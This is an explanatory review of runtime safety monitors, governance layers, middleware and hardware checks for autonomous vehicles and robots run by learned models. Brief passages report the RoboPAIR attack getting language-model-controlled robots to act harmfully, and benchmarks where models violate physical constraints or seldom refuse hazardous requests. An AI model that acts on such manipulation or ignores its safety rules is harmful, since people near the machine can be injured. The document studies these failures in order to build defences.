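A car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still drive into a closed road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor to cover such errors. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and checks distances, time to collision, and whether the car can still reach its required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its fuel budget. If any predicted step fails a check, the car keeps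 to its lane and slows down instead.

The researchers ran each method 108 times in a simple motorway simulator, with faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste time. Without a monitor, 44% of missions succeeded. A conventional Simplex monitor didn't improve on that, because it checked only driving safety and detected none of the faulty missions. The new monitor raised the success rate to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the success rate rose from 28% to 75% over 36 runs.

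Success rose from 52% when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72% with four steps, and was hardly any higher with eight. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on the number of steps it predicted.

In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri examined, the fallback had taken over but couldn't rescue the mission. In 24 of them, the car also failed to drive safely. Slowing down in its lane was a plausible response, but nobody had established which situations it would work in. The design therefore has the components of a Simplex system but no proven recoverable region, and a better monitor alone would not provide one.

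### Three assumptions behind every guarantee

All these methods depend on accurate estimates of the machine's state and surroundings, a correct model of how it moves, and commands taking effect in time. The RSS example shows what happens when one of these assumptions is wrong. The rear car follows at exactly the required 40.4 metres, and the front car brakes as hard as it can.

| Wrong assumption | Assumed | Actual | Rear car hits the stationary front car at |
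|---|---|---|---|
| State: distance to the front car | 40.4 m | 35.4 m | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| Dynamics: the rear car's braking on a wet road | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |
| Timing: response time | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 11.4 m/s (41 km/h) |

In each case, the monitor would have reported a sufficient distance. These are worst cases, in which the front car brakes at its limit and the rear car accelerates until it responds. The formula is correct, but its inputs don't match the real car.

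Engineers can build a margin into each assumption by subtracting the largest expected measurement error from the distance, assuming the car is loaded and braking on a wet road, and using the longest response time instead of the average. The guarantee then covers a wider range of conditions, but the car keeps even larger distances. A car could also measure its tyre grip and response time while driving and adjust its limits, although an error in those measurements would undermine the guarantee too.

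A safety case should state these assumptions as separate claims, each with its own evidence. For the Simplex truck, the proof supports the claim that braking from 1.28 metres is early enough. Brake tests with a full load have to support the figure of 1.6 m/s², which must be checked again when the floor or the tyres change.

### A fallback manoeuvre that did harm

The San Francisco taxi accident mentioned earlier happened on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. Its software then started to pull over, as it was programmed to do after minor collisions. The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before it stopped.

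Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent reported in January 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over. It also found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change their behaviour after collisions.

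A check of the lane and the roadside could have found nothing wrong with pulling over, because the danger was under the car. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, the car was outside the recoverable region, but its software treated it as inside because the state description had no reliable entry for a person beneath the vehicle. A proof that the car could steer accurately to the kerb would not have protected the woman underneath.

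Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. Engineers could have found the problem more easily by listing the conditions that would make each fallback manoeuvre harmful. For pulling over, these would include a person under the car, a cyclist alongside and a damaged wheel.

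Staying put isn't always right either. A car may have stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a burning vehicle, so it needs several fallback manoeuvres and a rule for choosing between them. That rule depends on perception, which brings back part of the problem that the simple controller was meant to avoid. The car can depend less on perception if it stays still after any collision until a person has checked it, unless it detects a specific danger in staying there. Some machines can't stay still at all, such as balancing robots that fall over without power.

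### How much caution is worth it?

A conservative safety layer has drawbacks that its proof doesn't cover, such as reducing how many cars a road can carry. At 20 metres a second, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,590 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, and about 1,170 with gaps of 56.5 metres. A busy motorway lane with human drivers carries around 2,000. Drivers also tend to move into large gaps, and the self-driving car then has to brake to restore its distance.

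Needless braking can cause injuries as well as delays, so a monitor setting that is sensible in a warehouse can be dangerous on a motorway. To take invented figures, suppose failing to intervene in a real danger injures someone half the time, while a needless stop in a warehouse injures someone once in 10,000 times. Intervening then reduces injuries if the chance of a real danger is above about 1 in 5,000. If a needless emergency stop on a crowded motorway injures someone once in 100 times, the threshold there is about 1 in 50.

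A Simplex monitor intervenes whenever it can't confirm that the next state is recoverable, even if an accident is very unlikely. Perception Simplex, for example, stopped nine cars out of ten for an obstacle that wasn't in their way. If the safety layer often intervenes needlessly, operators might switch it off, as they might with frequent false alarms.

The designers of Auto GCAS required first that the system do no harm, second that it not get in the pilot's way, and only third that it prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre still works. Waiting this long suits a fighter pilot who flies low on purpose, and it is possible because engineers know the aircraft's performance and the terrain precisely.

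A car near pedestrians has less reliable information, so it should usually intervene earlier but more gently. Releasing the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane, as in Synergistic Simplex, adds a few seconds to the trip and rarely endangers the car behind. It also shortens the stopping distance, so the car needs to brake hard less often. The car must still brake fully when it is about to leave the recoverable region, and the proof has to cover full braking even if gentler responses make it rare.

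## Where can a layer that enforces behavioural rules sit in the control loop?

A Simplex monitor or a barrier function can stop the warehouse truck from hitting anyone, but these physical limits don't cover where goods may be delivered. The truck could still take a pallet of solvent to the canteen at a safe speed. A governance layer adds rules against such deliveries and applies them between the model's proposed action and its execution. The layer's position in the control loop determines how fast it can intervene and which actions it can check.

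### What a robot may do

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, distinguish what a robot is able to do from what it is authorised to do. In their example, a care home resident asks a robot for insulin. A robot that can carry a meal tray can also carry a syringe, and no speed or force limit would stop it from doing so. But the robot has no authority to give medication, so it should refuse, call a nurse and record the request.

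The proposal ties each permission to one robot, one class of task and one site, so the same robot could work unsupervised in a warehouse but need supervision in a care home. Permission also depends on how closely the robot interacts physically with people and whether its model keeps learning after installation. If the robot stops meeting the conditions, the system suspends the permission without waiting for a human decision.

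For one level of independent work in a care home or hospital, the proposal requires at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. But by the statistics used earlier for road tests, a robot with that record could have a true rate of up to 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, almost five times the limit. Even 400 hours with no interventions would only show that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as unvalidated proposals. They also have a commercial interest, because their employer, Wybe Labs, developed both the certification scheme and the permission system they recommend.

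A site needs rules for people as well as robots. Anyone near the warehouse truck should be able to stop it, but perhaps only the shift supervisor should be able to restart it or approve an exception. The log has to record who did so and what information they had.

### One request, step by step

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that enforces behavioural rules. The model can only request skills from a fixed list, such as "grasp object", and can't command the motors directly. Each skill has a machine-readable data sheet. The sheet for grasping requires that the object is visible and the arm is ready, rates the risk as medium, and specifies how to undo the action (release the object and retract the arm).

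In their example, a mobile robot fetches an object from a workspace it shares with people. The request to grasp the object goes through these steps:

1. At admission, the layer checks whether the skill exists, whether the robot has permission to use it and whether it is suitable for shared spaces. It can accept, reject or postpone the request, or refer it to a person.
2. The policy check compares the details of the request with the rules for this site. Here it lowers the force and speed, so the model doesn't have to plan again.
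3. During the movement, an execution watcher compares sensor readings with the rules and the expected progress. When a person enters the robot's zone, the layer pauses the arm.
4. The layer switches to human supervision, and the robot resumes once the person has left.
5. If the grip becomes unstable, a recovery manager starts a routine that repositions the object safely. In other cases it might allow a limited number of retries, return to an earlier safe state or ask a person to take over.
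6. The log records the reduced force, the pause and the recovery.

The rules are separate from the model, so a site can change them without retraining. The same grasp could run at full speed in simulation and at reduced speed next to people. However, undoing a physical action is harder than one would expect from the data sheet. For example, releasing an object is harmless just above a table but dangerous above somebody's foot.

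Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass the checks, but the proof assumes that the motors accept commands only from the governance layer. On a real robot, engineers would have to verify that no maintenance port or other program can command the motors directly. If the governance layer crashes, the design stops all actions by default. That suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a drone or a balancing humanoid also needs a fallback controller that keeps working after the crash.

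### What 1,000 simulated trials found

Qin and colleagues tested this design in simulation, with 1,000 trials for each method. Half of the trials contained an unauthorised request, for example to enter a forbidden zone. In the other half, something went wrong after the action had started, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

The paper compares its layer with five alternatives. Two imitate the published systems AutoRT, which screens a robot's tasks against a written "robot constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan in two stages before execution.

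| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
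| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 91% |

Three methods had the same interception rate, 96.2%, because they used the same rule-checking procedure, so the figure is weak evidence of how the real AutoRT or RoboGuard would perform. No method blocked a legitimate request, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's unusually clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions.

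The detection rate of 61.3% is also largely a result of the set-up. The simulated watcher detects each violation with a probability that the researchers chose, rather than by analysing camera images. That probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the environment, averaging 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that this could make the result circular, and repeated the test with other settings. Detection rose from 0% at the lowest setting to 96.4% at the highest. These results don't include a false-alarm rate for each setting, which a developer would need to choose a setting.

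The watcher can't account for all of the drop in unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. At the lowest setting, it detected nothing, yet unsafe continuation was only 79.6%. About a fifth of the violations therefore didn't count as unsafe continuation even without any detection.

The watcher detected only 24.8% of the cases in which people came too close, mainly because three of the four simulated environments were designed to ignore this signal. One of those three was meant for real robots in restricted areas. Ignoring the signal there might be justified if a fence keeps people out, but someone would have to check that the fence is in place.

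The trials show that filtering before an action can't replace monitoring during it, because even a perfect check at the start would miss a person who arrives two seconds later. Detecting a problem isn't enough either, since removing the recovery manager reduced successful recovery from 93% to 31%. The study used no real robots and generated the human approvals at random, so it is still unknown how well this works on a real robot.

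### Fast rules, slower messages

Admission and the policy check together took 0.47 microseconds on average, and less than 0.72 microseconds in 99% of cases. The watcher added about 0.26 microseconds per step. These times are short because the software only compared a structured request with stored rules. They don't include the time a real robot needs to detect whether someone is standing next to it.

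On a robot that uses ROS 2 middleware, sending a request to the governance layer would take much longer than checking it. Qin and colleagues estimate that each call would take 100 to 500 microseconds. Even the upper estimate hardly matters for a model that makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds, but it would use half of every cycle in a balance controller that runs 1,000 times a second, like the one in Figure's Helix 02.

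Qin and colleagues therefore consider their layer unsuitable for sub-millisecond motor control and reflex-like collision avoidance, for which they recommend barrier functions or hardware interlocks. The layer also doesn't fit end-to-end models that output a continuous stream of movements, because it checks calls to named skills and these models make none. This excludes many VLAs, unless a separate planner calls them as skills.

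### A harmless instruction in a blocked aisle

The example from Or described earlier shows which checks can miss a dangerous action. A robot heading for a pallet is set to drive at 1.2 metres a second and needs 0.95 metres to stop, but only 0.8 metres of the partly hidden aisle are reliably clear. Under Or's proposed "runtime action authorisation", every proposed action must pass a set of checks before the machine carries it out. The table shows how the main checks apply here, assuming that the robot may use this aisle.

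| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Is the request harmless and part of the robot's work? | Pass |
| Place and task | May the robot drive here for this purpose? | Pass |
| Machine limits | Can the robot drive at 1.2 metres a second? | Pass |
| Information | Does the robot have reliable information about the aisle? | Fail |
| Time ahead | Can it stop within the distance that is reliably clear? | Fail |

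According to Or, the system should also have a safe alternative ready and keep a record that lets investigators reconstruct the decision. That record should include the evidence as well as the verdict. If the log contains only "aisle clear", investigators can't tell whether a scanner measured the free space or the software took it from last week's map.

As before, slowing down is enough. The highest speed v from which the robot can stop in 0.8 metres satisfies

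0.25v + v²/3.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so v ≈ 1.04 m/s.

This limit is valid only for a moment. After a tenth of a second at that speed, the robot is 10 cm closer to the hidden area and the limit has dropped to about 0.92 metres a second. A permission that covers the whole trip can't protect anyone at the corner, so the robot has to recalculate the limit in every control cycle.

The time a check takes also counts as reaction time. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a navigation system in which a language model takes 3 to 19 seconds to make each decision, and a faster action model takes 0.5 to 1 second for each step. At 1.2 metres a second, even a three-second decision would add 3.6 metres to a robot's stopping distance. A language model can decide whether the robot should fetch a pallet, but it is too slow to set the robot's speed at a corner.

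In his review, Or concludes that none of the research fields he covered provides a complete authorisation step between model and machine. He published the review under the name of STATE16, where he is founder and chief executive, so he may have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The pallet example is still sound, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Limits in the robot's middleware

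Lee and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules in the middleware. Every command from a model passes through it on the way to the motors, whether the model requests named skills or outputs continuous movements. A check there would therefore also work for the end-to-end models that Qin's layer can't handle.

Under this proposal, the developer declares which outputs the model may produce, how much computing time it may use and under what conditions its outputs are trustworthy. The middleware enforces the declaration through three functions.

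| Function | What it would do | What ROS 2 lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Check each command before it leaves the program, and pass, drop or replace it | ROS 2 can check the range of a program's settings, but not of the commands a model sends |
| Isolation | Reserve processor time and network capacity for the model, and keep it within them | Developers configure the two separately, and nothing checks that they fit together |
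| Transfer | Hand control to a verified fallback controller when the model leaves its declared conditions | Programs can be active or inactive, but an operator or start-up script has to switch them |

The functions depend on each other. If a steering command arrived too late to be safe, as in the earlier example, the middleware would reject it and could transfer control to the fallback controller.

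Lee and colleagues give a sample declaration for a mobile robot. It permits forward speeds of up to 1.5 metres a second, commands up to 5 milliseconds old and an unfamiliar-input score of up to 0.7. The robot in the blocked aisle would pass the speed check at 1.2 metres a second, and probably the unfamiliar-input check too, because the camera image shows an ordinary aisle. Projection can include a barrier function that takes obstacles into account, but that function needs the correct free distance. The middleware is a good place for the stopping-distance check, but it does not supply the information the check depends on.

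The sample's 5-millisecond age limit has a similar gap. The model may take 8 milliseconds to compute a command, so the limit can only count from when the command is ready, not from when the camera takes the image. A new command based on an old image would therefore pass.

One option in the proposal is to repeat the last accepted command when the layer rejects a new one. Without an expiry time, the repeated command could keep the robot driving towards the hidden area at 1.2 metres a second.

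Lee and colleagues present this as a design, without a finished system. They leave open how long a check can take in a loop that runs 1,000 times a second, and how long the model must behave well before it regains control. Someone also has to show that the declared limits are safe, because the middleware would enforce a wrong limit as reliably as a right one. Faults outside the middleware can also defeat it, such as a network device delivering large messages ahead of small ones.

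Lee and colleagues aim their proposal at machines where a model's output directly affects movement, computing load and network traffic. They see no need for it if a verified controller already limits what the model can do, as on a truck with an independent scanner and brake.

### Checks in hardware

Software checks share processors and networks with other programs, so they can run late, and a fault or an attack may bypass them. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes moving some rules into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Its main application is groups of drones and ground robots that must coordinate.

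The AI software would send the chip short messages containing the topic, the sender, a confidence value, the time and an expiry date. The chip would release an action only if the necessary messages had arrived in time and a person had approved the action where the rules require it. Below the chip, separate circuits near the motors would limit thrust and handle emergency stops.

Such a chip responds within a predictable time and could enforce "no take-off without approval" even if the planning software crashed. But it processes only the labels that the software attaches. In the blocked aisle, it could reject a message based on an old map once the message had expired. If the perception software wrongly reported with high confidence that the aisle was clear, the chip would still allow the movement.

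Rules enforced in hardware are also harder to change during a mission, for instance when a drone fails and the others have to take over its task. Borghoff and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Their paper describes a concept, with no prototype or measurements, so the expected speed and reliability are still assumptions.

### Rules for the model itself

Developers can also write the rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them. AutoRT does this with its robot constitution, which a language model uses to review each proposed task and reject unsafe ones. Developers don't have to list every forbidden object, because the model can recognise that a rule about sharp objects covers a broken bottle as well as a knife. But it is hard to verify that the model will do so every time.

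Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark tests how well models understand such rules. According to Eide and Holt, it covers the risk of injury in described or pictured situations, limits specific to a particular robot's body, and dangers that develop in a video. Every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of the constraints on tasks that combined the robot's limits, physics and images.

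These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Smaller models, which can run on the robot itself, scored lower on the benchmark than large ones in data centres. The large models are slower, and the robot needs a network connection to use them. However capable the model is, a limit in the motor controller is a better way to enforce a rule such as "do not lift more than 5 kg".

Other results support the same conclusion. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a test of household-style robot tasks in which even the most cautious system refused only 10% of hazardous requests. RoboPAIR, an attack mentioned by Or, got robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful actions. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions fails once somebody gets the model to ignore it.

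RoboGuard puts the check outside the model that plans the robot's actions. According to both papers, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. However, it checks the plan before the robot starts, so it would not detect a person who walks into the aisle afterwards. The plan in the pallet example looks harmless, and RoboGuard would need reliable information about the hidden space to reject it.

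### Which check belongs at which speed

A single rule may need checks at several levels. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) traces "yield to pedestrians" from a traffic rule down to a brake command. The path planner turns the rule into a sideways distance of at least 0.5 metres and a stop before the crossing if a pedestrian is within two seconds of reaching it. The motion controller then works out how hard to brake.

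This translation loses information. A pedestrian 4.5 metres from the crossing, walking at 1.5 metres a second, will reach it in three seconds, so the robot doesn't have to stop. If the pedestrian starts running at 4 metres a second, the time drops to just over one second, and the planner has to apply the same traffic rule again immediately.

Odinokov and Yavorskiy want to train a model on simulated hazards to estimate how close a machine is to its safety limits, and to use those limits in Lee's projection step. The gate would then depend on another learned model. They work for SafePi.ai and were still building a first version, so there are no results yet.

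The table shows where the checks described so far could sit in the control loop. It also includes *Pre-VLA* (2026), a learned check that evaluates a VLA's next batch of actions before the robot carries it out. The times are approximate and vary between machines.

| Level | Time for a decision | What to check | Example on the warehouse truck | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Minutes to months | Whether this robot may do this work at this site | May it work the night shift without a supervisor? | Permissions as proposed by Eide and Holt |
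| Task | About 1 to 20 seconds | Request, place, tool and people involved | May it take solvent to the canteen? | Qin's admission and policy check, robot constitutions, RoboGuard |
| Trajectory | About 0.1 to 1 second | Whether the next movement is safe and rests on reliable information | How fast may it pass the hidden corner? | Stopping-distance check, Simplex, *Pre-VLA* |
| Motor command | About 1 to 10 milliseconds | Speed, force and age of the command | Does it brake if no new command arrives? | Lee's projection, barrier functions, hardware limits |

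Qin's execution watcher doesn't fit into a single row, because it has to run throughout the task and react at the speed of the trajectory level. Software that manages a robot's models can connect the levels. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), for example, describes a system in which a learned model chooses the actions and the surrounding software handles safety monitoring and logging. The system also matches the model's timing to the robot's. Information has to pass from lower levels to higher ones too. If the truck keeps braking at the same corner, the task level should choose another route.

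A machine doesn't need a separate computer for each row, but a slow check must never hold up a faster one. If the truck's brake has to wait for a language model's output, the brake can't respond any faster than the model does.

### Can a rule layer carry an integrity level?

The case for governance layers is that engineers have long limited how robots move, but little limits what a general-purpose model decides to do. An integrator can settle those decisions in advance only if the robot's tasks are fixed. Results from ASIMOV-2.0 and SafeAgentBench suggest that models can't yet be trusted to make safe decisions on their own.

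The argument against relying on such layers for safety is that they fail far too often. Suppose a model proposes one dangerous unauthorised action an hour. A layer that intercepts 96.2% of these actions lets one through about every 26 hours. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the layer could miss no more than one such action in a million. Showing this by testing alone would require the layer to intercept about three million such actions in a row.

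Both arguments are right, but they apply to different rules. Whether a rule can meet an integrity level depends mainly on the information it needs. "Stay out of zone 4" needs only the robot's position, which engineers can measure with rated sensors and check with a few lines of code. "Do not hand sharp tools to children" needs a model that recognises both tools and children, and that model has all the problems of a learned pedestrian detector, even if the rule is written in a formal language.

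Developers can still use the less reliable rules if a failure can't weaken the physical protection. The governance layer might lower the truck's speed limit from 1.5 to 0.5 metres a second near the canteen, but it should not be able to raise the limit above 1.5 or switch off the scanner. If the layer makes a mistake, the truck may enter the canteen, but it will still stop for people. The layer's permissions should also expire. If each one lasts two seconds and the layer freezes, a truck driving at 1.2 metres a second travels at most 2.4 metres before the fallback controller starts to brake.

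This arrangement doesn't help when the decision itself is dangerous, such as when a care robot gently hands a resident the wrong medicine. If nobody can show that the software prevents this reliably enough, the care home can keep the medicine in a locked cabinet that only a nurse can open.
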